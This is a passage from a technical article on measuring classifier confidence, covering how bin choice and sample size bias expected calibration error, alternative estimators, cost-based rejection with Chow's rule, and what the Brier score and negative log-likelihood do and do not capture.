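Both of score B's values, 0.99 and 0.98, fall in the top bin. Their average is 0.988 and the accuracy is 0.8, so ECE is 0.188. If each value forms its own group, the eight correct predictions have a gap of 0.01 and the two errors have a gap of 0.98. ECE is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.98, or 0.204. The shared bin gives a lower ECE because underconfidence in the correct predictions offsets part of the overconfidence in the wrong ones.

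### How the choice of bins changes the result

The offsetting can be much larger. Suppose 50 predictions have a confidence of 0.49 and are all wrong, and another 50 have a confidence of 0.51 and are all right. With 15 equal-width bins, all 100 fall in the bin from 0.467 to 0.533, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so ECE is 0. With ten bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups, and ECE is 0.49.

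Kumar and colleagues prove that for any set of bins and any continuous score, there are data on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. With unlimited data, binning can understate the true error but not overstate it. They also tested an ImageNet classifier recalibrated with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. On 25,000 images, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, while finer bins gave at least twice that. These figures use squared differences, but the pattern was the same for ordinary ECE.

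### Why small samples inflate ECE

Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but they contain fewer predictions, so chance creates larger gaps between accuracy and confidence in each bin. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so these gaps add up instead of cancelling. The table shows the average ECE for 1,000 predictions from a perfectly calibrated score with values close to 0.8, so the true calibration error is 0 in every row.

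| Number of bins | Predictions per bin | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.097 |

Score A's ECE of 0 is therefore partly luck. Even if its predictions are correct 80% of the time in the long run, only about 30% of samples of ten will contain exactly eight correct predictions.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidence scores distributed like those of a CIFAR-10 network. With 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins, the measured error was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem because researchers mostly use ECE to judge methods meant to produce such models.

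Grouping predictions into bins lowers the measured error and chance raises it, so some number of bins gives the least bias. Roelofs and colleagues found that this number grows with the sample size. For the squared version of the metric, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the sampling bias becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the test set. If the bins keep narrowing while the number of predictions in each stays limited, the measured error never reaches zero, even for a perfectly calibrated score. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) call this a noise floor in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*. They also warn that analysts can change the result, deliberately or not, by their choice of bins.

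An analyst can estimate the noise floor for a test set by keeping the confidence scores, randomly marking each prediction as correct with a probability equal to its score, and recalculating ECE. Repeating this many times shows what ECE values perfectly calibrated scores would produce with the same bins and sample size. If the simulated values are usually around 0.03, an observed ECE of 0.03 is little evidence of miscalibration.

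### Alternatives and what each repairs

**Equal-mass bins** each contain the same number of predictions. This helps with neural networks, whose confidence scores are often mostly close to 1, because equal-width bins would put most predictions in one bin and only a few in the others. For score B, two equal-mass bins give an ECE of 0.198 and five give 0.204, the same as giving each of the two values its own bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins had lower bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tested.

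The number of bins is still arbitrary, so they also propose a sweep to choose it. The sweep starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next as confidence rises. This assumes that more confident predictions are more accurate, so it suits scores that rank predictions reasonably well. To test the effect on decisions, they chose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. Standard binning led to the best method for three classifiers, and the sweep led to it for seven. The best method was itself estimated from curves fitted to the data.

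**Debiased estimators** subtract the part of the error that chance would be expected to produce. For squared differences, the corrected value for a bin with n predictions is

(accuracy − average confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (n − 1)

If seven out of ten predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right, the squared difference is 0.010 and the correction is 0.023. Subtracting the correction gives a slightly negative result, so the bin provides no evidence of miscalibration. If only five are right, the squared difference is 0.090, and 0.062 remains after the correction. The correction accounts for noise but not for opposite errors that cancel within a bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that the debiased estimator worked better for perfectly calibrated models and the sweep worked better for miscalibrated ones.

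**Cumulative differences** avoid bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the predictions from least to most confident and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. They divide the total by the number of predictions and report the difference between its highest and lowest values, including the starting value of zero. For score B, the two errors lower the total to −0.196 and the eight correct predictions then raise it to −0.188, so the result is 0.196.

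This distance is the largest total miscalibration over any continuous range of confidence. For a perfectly calibrated score it shrinks towards zero as the test set grows, and with 10,000 predictions its average is at most about 0.008. Its size isn't comparable with ECE because it is not an average gap. The distance can be small when a score alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence, because the running total keeps reversing. It also matters how a program handles ties. For score A, the distance is 0 if the program adds the ten tied predictions together, but between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on their order, if it adds them one at a time.

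**Held-out recalibration** treats measurement as a prediction problem. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a recalibration map on part of the test data. They use it on the rest only to predict whether each confidence score is too low or too high. The estimate is the average of

(+1 if the map raises the score, −1 if it lowers it) × (outcome − confidence)

For score B, the correct map raises 0.99 and lowers 0.98, which gives (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.98) ÷ 10, or 0.204. A map that gets some directions wrong can only lower the expected estimate, so on average the method never overstates the error. The method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence, which ordinary ECE doesn't do. Overconfidence accounts for 0.196 of B's 0.204, and underconfidence for 0.008.

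Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, using artificial labels drawn from known probabilities so they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the draws, while versions of their own method, V-ECE, did so in 13% to 34%. Yet 15 equal-mass bins were about as accurate overall as the default version of V-ECE. Estimators that fit and measure on the same data were also better at ordering models by their absolute calibration error, which is often the purpose of a comparison.

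The benchmark comes from the inventors of one of the estimators it compares, and it mostly contains well-calibrated classifiers for tabular data (the median true error was 0.012). Its results may not carry over to badly calibrated image classifiers. For a single score, it still gives little reason to abandon equal-mass bins. The case for the new method is stronger for whole vectors, where it recovered a median of 72% of the absolute error. The only earlier estimator in that comparison was too high in 99% of the draws.

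Before comparing ECE values from different papers, readers should check the number and type of bins, the size of the test set and the formula. For example, Roelofs and colleagues square the differences, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues weight each bin by its width instead of its share of the predictions.

### Uses that need the number itself

If a doctor sees only the top diagnosis and its score, calibration of the top prediction may be enough. If the screen also shows a 10% chance of aggressive cancer, that probability needs to be calibrated too.

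Calibration also matters when a score is used in another calculation. Suppose a treatment works in 70% of correctly diagnosed patients and never works after a wrong diagnosis. A confidence of 0.9 in the diagnosis then suggests a 63% chance of success. If only 60% of diagnoses with that score are right, the actual chance is 42%. Knowing that this patient's score is higher than another's doesn't help to correct the estimate.

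Another such use is deciding whether the cost of an error justifies rejecting a case. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost L and a rejection cost R. If the probability of error is p, answering costs p × L on average and rejecting always costs R. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

p × L > R, or p > R ÷ L

If the loss for an error is set to 1, Chow's rule rejects a prediction when its probability of error exceeds the loss for rejecting it. With a calibrated confidence score, the probability of error is 1 minus the score.

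In the next example, a review costs 10 and always gives the right answer, but the cost of an error varies by case.

| Confidence | Probability of error | Cost of an error | Expected cost of answering | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | review |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 50 | 5 | answer |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 20 | 6 | answer |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 100 | 40 | review |

Chow's rule sends the most confident case to review and answers two less confident ones, which no single threshold on confidence can do. Its expected cost over the four cases is 31, compared with 40 for the best single threshold, which sends all four to review.

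Now suppose the model reports 0.995, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.93 for the same cases. The order is the same, but the expected costs of answering appear to be only 5, 1, 1 and 7. The system answers all four, and the true expected cost is 101, more than three times what it would be with calibrated scores.

A low overall ECE doesn't guarantee good decisions when some errors matter more than others. At a confidence of 0.95, high-stakes cases might be wrong 10% of the time and low-stakes ones almost never, while the overall error rate is still the expected 5%. Evaluators should therefore check calibration separately for high-stakes and low-stakes cases.

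Jaeger and colleagues argue that filtering needs only a good ranking. This still holds when every error is equally harmful, because a strictly increasing distortion of the scores changes the value of the best threshold but not which cases it rejects. With two or three levels of harm, the operator can set a separate threshold for each. Calibration becomes necessary when the harm varies too much from case to case for separate thresholds to be practical, or when it changes after deployment and nobody has time to search for new ones.

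### Whether better calibration improves ranking

Applying a strictly increasing function to the confidence scores alone preserves their order, so AUROC_f, AURC and AUGRC stay the same however much ECE changes.

Temperature scaling is different because it uses all the logits, dividing them by a constant (the temperature) chosen on held-out data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made it a standard method by showing that it was the simplest and fastest recalibration method tested and often the most effective. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, so temperature scaling keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, but with three or more it can change that order.

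Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) give an example with two images and four classes in *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*.

| Image | Class probabilities | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.594 |
| Second | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.771 |

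A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the classes. In the first image, another class scores close to the top class and keeps a large share of the probability. In the second, the other three classes all score far lower, so the top class gains more. A temperature above 1 can reverse the order of two images in the same way. Reordering could help or harm the ranking, because the temperature is chosen to fit the probabilities, not to separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

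Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether calibration methods help in practice. They compared ordinary training with five training methods known to improve calibration, using four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and running each experiment three times. The table shows two of these methods on CIFAR-10. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. FPR@95 here is the share of errors accepted when 95% of correct predictions are accepted.

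| Network and training | ECE, % | AUROC_f, % | AURC × 1,000 | FPR@95, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, ordinary | 4.14 | 90.76 | 9.94 | 45.01 |
| ResNet110, mixup | 2.97 | 86.93 | 15.05 | 41.18 |
| ResNet110, focal loss | 1.60 | 90.70 | 10.70 | 45.85 |
| DenseNet, ordinary | 2.96 | 92.87 | 6.20 | 38.20 |
| DenseNet, mixup | 1.39 | 91.17 | 8.57 | 37.88 |
| DenseNet, focal loss | 1.36 | 92.31 | 7.17 | 41.75 |

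ECE improved in all four comparisons, while AUROC_f and AURC got worse, though only slightly for ResNet110 with focal loss. Label smoothing worsened them most, lowering AUROC_f on ResNet110 by about 9 points. These methods also change the classifier, but extra errors don't explain mixup's much worse AURC on ResNet110, because the gap between AURC and excess AURC implies an error rate of about 6% with either ordinary training or mixup.

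Mixup did improve some results. On ResNet110, it lowered FPR@95, a lenient threshold, even though it ranked predictions worse overall. On CIFAR-100, it improved AURC for three of the four networks. Temperature scaling had a smaller effect. It made failure prediction slightly worse when the temperature was chosen on validation data, and improved it only negligibly even with the best temperature for the test set.

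According to Zhu and colleagues, the conflict arises because many calibration methods reduce an overconfident network's confidence on every prediction. That brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but it also makes correct predictions underconfident and removes information about which images are difficult.

The same paper shows that calibration and ranking can improve together. It combines two training techniques that look for weights that can change slightly without much effect on the network's loss. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, the combination lowered ECE from 4.14% to 0.50% and raised AUROC_f from 90.8% to 93.8%. A lower ECE therefore doesn't show whether the ranking got better or worse, so a paper that claims to improve both calibration and ranking should measure each separately.

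Kubaty and colleagues studied early-exit networks, which have classifiers attached to their intermediate layers and stop as soon as one of them is confident enough. Some researchers had calibrated these classifiers, hoping to save computation. In one experiment, Kubaty and colleagues calibrated each classifier with temperature scaling, then multiplied the temperatures by 0.3 to make the network overconfident. The overconfident version had much worse ECE but a better trade-off between accuracy and computation.

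In another experiment, they distorted the confidence scores with a strictly increasing function. With 100 classes, the function turns a confidence of 0.9 into about 0.38 or 0.985, depending on its setting. ECE got much worse, but the trade-off necessarily stayed about the same, because they set the thresholds so that a fixed share of inputs would stop at each classifier, and an increasing function doesn't change which inputs those are. For the same reason, the gain in the temperature experiment must have come from a change in how the inputs were ordered by confidence.

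They also trained a small additional network to decide when to stop, using the largest class probabilities from the current and earlier classifiers. They evaluated the stopping decisions using AUROC with a modified label. Stopping counts as right if the current classifier is correct or if every later classifier would be wrong, since continuing would then waste computation. The table gives accuracy at three levels of computation, with ECE and the modified AUROC averaged over the classifiers.

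| Network and dataset | Version | Accuracy at 25%, 50% and 75% of computation | ECE | Modified AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 71.4, 75.0, 75.5 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | temperature-scaled | 71.9, 75.3, 75.5 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | trained to stop | 73.3, 75.7, 75.6 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | ordinary | 39.7, 71.0, 80.2 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
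| Vision transformer, ImageNet | temperature-scaled | 39.4, 72.0, 80.3 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | trained to stop | 40.2, 72.5, 80.4 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by about 90% but changed accuracy by one point at most. The version trained to stop was more accurate at every level, despite an ECE of 0.15. Its advantage comes from extra information and a training goal that matches the task, not from poor calibration. Its ECE is high partly because it learns to stop early on hopeless cases as well as correct ones, so its score is not meant to equal the probability of being correct.

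## What the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score measure

Score A has a perfect expected calibration error, and score B has a perfect AUROC_f. The negative log-likelihood (NLL, also called log loss) and the Brier score depend on both calibration and how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Both losses are lower for A than for B, although only B can be used to filter out the errors.

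### Two versions of each loss

Both losses compare probabilities with what happened, and lower is better. Most papers calculate them on the class probabilities:

NLL = average of −ln(probability given to the true class)

Brier score = average of the sum over classes of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A second version of each loss ignores the classes and tests a single event, that the prediction is correct. It needs only a confidence s between 0 and 1 and an outcome z, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

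NLL = average of −ln s for right predictions and −ln(1 − s) for wrong ones

Brier score = average of (s − z)²

The table applies both versions to the photograph with probabilities of about 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for fox and 0.09 for dog.

| True class | NLL, classes | NLL, correctness | Brier, classes | Brier, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Fox | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.44 |
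| Dog | 2.41 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 0.44 |

If the animal is not a cat, the class version depends on how much probability the classifier gave to the right alternative, while the correctness version scores both mistakes the same. With two classes, the two versions of the NLL are identical, and the class version of the Brier score is twice the correctness version. Papers often use "Brier score" for either version, so readers need to check which one they are comparing.

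The class version can reveal errors that no measure of the top prediction can. In the tumour example, correcting the probability of aggressive cancer from 10% to 40% and that of other conditions from 40% to 10% lowers the class version of the Brier score from 0.76 to 0.58 and that of the NLL from 1.36 to 0.94. The correctness versions stay at 0.25 and 0.69.

The NLL uses only the probability of the true class, while the Brier score uses the probabilities of all classes. Suppose the true class gets 0.4. The prediction is wrong if one other class gets 0.6, and right if two others get 0.3 each. The NLL is 0.92 in both cases, but the Brier score is 0.72 for the wrong prediction and 0.54 for the right one.

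### Strict propriety

A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the reported probabilities are the true ones. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard account of the theory and lists both the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score as strictly proper, with their signs reversed so that higher is better.

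The proof for the binary Brier score is short. Let q be the true chance that a prediction is correct, and p the reported one. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so reporting any other value gives a higher expected loss.

Some plausible losses lack this property. If the loss is the absolute difference |p − z| and the true chance is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected loss of 0.32, but reporting 1 gives only 0.20, so a forecaster does better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery find the same fault in the "linear score", which rewards a forecaster in proportion to the probability density placed on what happened. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because any class probabilities with the same top class as the honest ones also maximize it.

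Researchers first studied these rules as rewards for human experts. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) recounts that a proper rule gives an expert no reason to report anything but an honest probability. That guarantee applies to one forecaster choosing what to report, and it doesn't determine which of two imperfect scores is more useful, as A and B show.

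### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the binary Brier score into three terms. Applied to the correctness event, the formula groups predictions that have the same score and compares the share of correct predictions in each group with the score and with the overall accuracy:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average of (share correct in the group − score)².
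- Resolution is the average of (share correct in the group − overall accuracy)².
- Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy).

Both averages weight each group by its number of predictions. The formula follows from the identity in the proof above. If a share f of a group is correct and its score is p, the group's average loss is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaged over all groups, the first term is the calibration error and the second is uncertainty minus resolution, which many papers call refinement error.

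Bröcker showed that every strictly proper loss splits in the same way, but with its own measures of distance and uncertainty. For the NLL, the uncertainty is the entropy of the outcome's overall distribution.

| Score and loss | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Brier | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| B, Brier | 0.192 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.192 |
| A, NLL | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
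| B, NLL | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.790 |

B has the highest resolution possible at this accuracy, but its calibration error is larger than its resolution. Almost all of that error comes from the two wrong predictions at 0.98. Bröcker warns that a poorly calibrated forecast can score worse overall than another forecast even when it contains all the other's information, as B's does compared with A's constant 0.8.

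*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, by Siegert, gives a simpler way to calculate the terms, as differences between losses. When each score is replaced with the share of correct predictions in its group, the drop in loss is the calibration error. The resolution is how much lower the remaining loss is than the loss from a constant score equal to the overall accuracy. For B, the replacement maps 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0, and both losses fall to 0. A's only value already matches its accuracy, so its Brier score stays at 0.160. *Calibeating* (2022) describes the remaining loss as the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the forecast values can reach, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the result to every proper loss. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, conclude that statistical correction can repair calibration but not resolution.

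B's map would be risky on new data, because it maps a score of 0.99 to 1, and a single wrong prediction with that score would then have an infinite NLL. A safer map comes from adding one imaginary right and one imaginary wrong prediction to each group, which gives 0.9 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0. On the original ten predictions, the Brier score would then be 0.021 and the NLL 0.142, still far below A's.

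### Why taking B at face value is costly

A proper loss measures how well decisions turn out when the system acts on the scores as stated. Suppose an error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of R, so that Chow's rule answers when confidence is at least t = 1 − R. Compared with someone who knows which answers are right, the system incurs an extra penalty of t when it accepts an error and 1 − t when it rejects a correct answer. The binary Brier score is twice this extra penalty, averaged evenly over t from 0 to 1. The NLL is a similar average but weights each t by 1 ÷ (t(1 − t)), which is very large near 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery trace this representation to work by Schervish in 1989.

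The table shows the average wasted cost per prediction for A and B.

| Threshold t | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| 0.985 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

At t = 0.9, A rejects everything, which is the better choice when one answer in five is wrong, while B accepts both errors. B does worse than A for t between 0.8 and 0.98, and better only between 0.98 and 0.99. But an operator who can set the threshold on validation data doesn't have to use t. With B, a threshold of 0.985 accepts every correct answer and rejects both errors, which is the best result whatever the penalty for rejection. A's lower loss is therefore a reason to choose A only if someone will act on the scores without adjusting them.

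### Resolution is related to ranking but is not AUROC_f

A confidence score needs some resolution to rank predictions at all. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) describes refinement as related to the area under the ROC curve, but the two differ in important ways.

Resolution does not depend on whether the right predictions get the higher scores. If B gave 0.98 to its right predictions and 0.99 to its wrong ones, its resolution would still be 0.160, but its AUROC_f would fall from 1 to 0. The scores would still separate right predictions from wrong ones, so a recalibration map could reverse their order. Without that map, a system that answers only above a confidence threshold would accept the wrong predictions first.

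Resolution also gives extra weight to groups whose accuracy is far from the average. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 predictions right. Score J gives low confidence to ten predictions, all wrong, and high confidence to the other 90. Score K gives high confidence to 40 predictions, all right, and low confidence to the other 60. Both have an AUROC_f of 0.75, and therefore the same AUGRC. J's resolution is 0.071 and K's is 0.027, because the 0% accuracy of J's low-confidence group is much further from the 80% average than the 100% accuracy of K's high-confidence group.

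Resolution is also harder to estimate than AUROC_f. When every prediction has a different score, each forms its own group, and the share of correct predictions in each group is either 0 or 1. Scores C and D would then both have the maximum resolution of 0.160, although C ranks an error first. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that resolution and uncertainty then cancel, so the calibration error equals the whole loss.

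Analysts usually respond by grouping the scores into bins, but bins can hide resolution. If B's two values share a bin, the calibration error is 0.035 and the resolution is 0. The terms then no longer add up to the Brier score, because 0.035 − 0 + 0.160 is 0.195, not 0.192. Siegert avoids the mismatch by calculating the terms as differences between actual losses. The recalibration map can still overfit. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the decomposition of a sample's loss overestimates how much recalibration could achieve.

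### What one confident error costs

The two losses treat a confident error very differently. Here is what a single wrong prediction contributes in the correctness versions.

| Confidence in the wrong prediction | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

In a test set of 10,000 predictions, one error with a confidence of 1 adds 0.0001 to the average Brier score and makes the average NLL infinite.

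Rounding can produce such a case. If the top logit exceeds the true class's logit by 18, the class version of the NLL is about 18 when calculated directly from the logits. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to 1, which makes the correctness version infinite. Programs often avoid infinity by capping probabilities just below 1, but the cap is arbitrary and can noticeably change the average loss on a small test set. In this example, a cap at 1 − 10⁻⁷ would give a loss of 16.1, and a cap at 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ would give 34.5.

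The NLL's heavy penalty for confident errors suits applications in which an error is thousands of times worse than a review, because those correspond to thresholds very close to 1. Like AURC, the NLL is less suitable when the test labels contain mistakes, because it heavily penalizes a good classifier's confident answers to mislabelled images. The Brier score limits this penalty, but it also barely distinguishes a confidence of 0.99 in a wrong answer from one of 0.9999.

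### The dispute over a single measure

One reason to use a proper loss as the main measure is that calibration alone is not enough, as *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out and score A illustrates. A proper loss also measures resolution. Bröcker considers this a justification for proper losses in general, since calibration and resolution are both desirable for reasons unrelated to scoring rules. A proper loss is also a reasonable summary when the costs of errors vary and are unknown in advance, because it averages over many possible costs.

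Jaeger and colleagues object that a combined measure dilutes the evaluation when a use needs only ranking or only calibration, and they ask which concrete applications need both. One is Chow's rule with costs that vary by case, which requires accurate probabilities and scores that differ between easy and hard cases. But the clinic that reviews the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence would wrongly choose A over B if it relied on these losses.

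Results from Moon and colleagues show the problem on real data. The table compares ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with a method that averages a network's outputs over snapshots saved during training. The losses use the class probabilities.

| Network and method | NLL | Brier × 100 | ECE, % | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ordinary | 0.379 | 11.30 | 5.20 | 7.10 |
| VGG-16, averaged | 0.206 | 9.26 | 1.61 | 7.15 |
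| ResNet110, ordinary | 0.334 | 10.19 | 4.46 | 9.11 |
| ResNet110, averaged | 0.194 | 8.82 | 1.38 | 6.71 |
| DenseNet, ordinary | 0.223 | 8.33 | 3.20 | 5.15 |
| DenseNet, averaged | 0.166 | 7.65 | 1.00 | 5.31 |

Averaging lowered the NLL by a quarter or more on every network. AURC improved on ResNet110 but was slightly worse on the other two networks, by less than the standard deviation over five runs, so averaging did not produce a better filter there. Accuracy changed by less than a quarter of a point in each pair, and the large drop in ECE suggests that much of the improvement in the losses came from calibration.

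The objection is strongest when papers report only the total score. Reporting calibration error and refinement separately addresses much of it, although refinement still isn't the same as the ranking that a threshold uses.

### Comparing models after recalibration

Another remedy is to recalibrate every model before comparing losses. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that log-likelihoods are comparable only when each model uses its best temperature, because the temperature a network learns in training can be far from the best one for test data. The paper calls the log-likelihood at the best temperature the calibrated log-likelihood, and treats the model and its recalibration as one system.

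Temperature scaling reverses the order of A and B. If we treat their scores as two-class probabilities, A's best temperature is 1, so its NLL stays at 0.500. B's best temperature on the ten predictions is about 2.9, which changes 0.99 to 0.83 and 0.98 to 0.79 and lowers its NLL from 0.790 to 0.464. That is still well above the 0 B reached with an unrestricted map, because a single temperature can't move 0.98 below 0.5. The loss after temperature scaling therefore still includes some calibration error.

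Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) use the same idea in *Rethinking Early Stopping* to decide when to stop training. They define refinement error as the loss left after the best possible recalibration, and estimate it by applying temperature scaling after every pass through the training data. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, calibration error and refinement error were lowest at different times, so the network with the lowest validation loss, which is the one usually kept, was a compromise that minimised neither. They recommend keeping the network with the lowest refinement error and calibrating it afterwards, which gave lower test losses across several kinds of data and model.

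That recommendation concerns the class probabilities. Temperature scaling can be undone exactly, so it preserves all the information in the full probability vector and leaves the vector's refinement unchanged. But it can change how predictions rank by top probability, so the resolution of the correctness event may change. A network chosen for its refinement over all classes may not be the best at separating its own right answers from its wrong ones.

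Accuracy still affects the Brier score after recalibration, as *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation* acknowledges. Recalibrated score J has a Brier score of 0.089 on the correctness event. A classifier with 95% accuracy that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95 gets 0.048, even though its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Weather forecasters often adjust for such differences with a skill score, here 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty term. J gets 0.44 and the constant score gets 0. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying loss is proper, so forecasters may no longer get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. The adjustment is unnecessary for confidence functions tested on one frozen classifier, because the uncertainty term of the correctness event is the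 same for all of them.

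## Why strictly proper losses cannot score every confidence function

Strictly proper losses such as the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score need probabilities, which many confidence functions don't supply. These losses compare a probability distribution over a defined set of outcomes with the outcome that occurred. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) first defines the set of outcomes, then defines a forecast as a probability measure on that set. A confidence function could return −3 or 412, and even a value between 0 and 1 may not be the probability of anything.

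For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues reject both losses for comparing arbitrary confidence functions. Traub and colleagues agree, because they want a metric that also works with scores from outside the classifier. Both groups mean the class versions of the losses, and they are right about those. The correctness versions can handle more scores because they need only the probability that the prediction is right.

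### Which loss fits which score

| Confidence function | Does the class version test it? | Can the correctness version use its raw value? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | only as one entry of the vector | yes |
| Largest logit | no | no |
| Feature distance | no | no |
| Entropy | no | no |
| Learned correctness score | no | yes, if it estimates the probability of being right |
| External checker | no | yes, if it reports that probability |

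The largest logit for the cat photograph is 2, which can't be a probability. An analyst could put all three logits through the softmax and calculate the class version of the loss, but that would evaluate the class probabilities instead of the largest logit. Adding 10 to every logit would change the confidence score but not the loss. A feature distance is even less like a probability, because it isn't defined in terms of the classes or whether the prediction is right.

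Entropy is easier to mistake for a probability, because dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1 that rises with confidence. For the photograph, this score is 0.24, while the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.67. With two classes, the entropy determines the larger probability, so an analyst could convert one into the other, but this is impossible with three classes because different largest probabilities can have the same entropy. For example, the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same entropy as roughly 0.77, 0.115 and 0.115.

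A strictly proper loss on correctness suits a learned confidence score only if the score was trained to predict correctness. ConfidNet is instead trained to predict the probability the classifier gave the true class. Suppose the classifier gives three classes 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first is the true one. The prediction is right, but ConfidNet's target is 0.4, so even a ConfidNet that matched its target exactly would get a Brier score of 0.36.

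An external checker could be a second model that reads a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The correctness version of the loss can score that estimate directly, but it can't score marks out of ten. If the checker only passes or fails each answer, an analyst can treat the verdicts as 1 and 0. The Brier score is then the share of wrong verdicts, and a single wrong verdict makes the NLL infinite. The probability must also refer to the event being tested, so an analyst testing whether a whole task succeeds can't use the probability that one step is right.

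### The class version ignores the confidence function

The confidence score g(x) doesn't appear in the formula for the class version of the NLL, so all confidence functions on one frozen classifier get the same value.

Jaeger and colleagues tested a vision transformer on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. Its AUROC_f was 90.3% with the maximum softmax probability and 84.5% with the largest logit. Both scores come with the same class probabilities, so the NLL is the same and can't show which score ranks the predictions better. Multiplying a score by −1 would turn an AUROC_f of 90% into 10%, but it wouldn't change the NLL. If two methods get different NLLs, their class probabilities differ, and the NLL is comparing those probabilities rather than the confidence scores.

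### Why squeezing a score into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't help

If we rescale a raw score to look like a probability and then use the correctness version, the loss depends on which rescaling we choose, and infinitely many rescalings preserve the score's order.

Suppose scores C and D each give ten predictions raw values s from 10 (most confident) to 1 (least confident). C's errors are at s = 10 and s = 1, and D's are at s = 6 and s = 5. The table gives the Brier score after each of three order-preserving rescalings.

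| Rescaled value | Brier score, C | Brier score, D |
|---|---|---|
| s ÷ 11 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| (s ÷ 11)² | 0.504 | 0.437 |
| 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s) | 0.155 | 0.207 |

C and D tie under the first rescaling, D has the lower loss under the second, and C has the lower loss under the third. The rescalings don't change AUROC_f, AURC or AUGRC. The loss therefore mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of formula. Most of these losses are also higher than the 0.160 for score A, which is 0.8 for every prediction.

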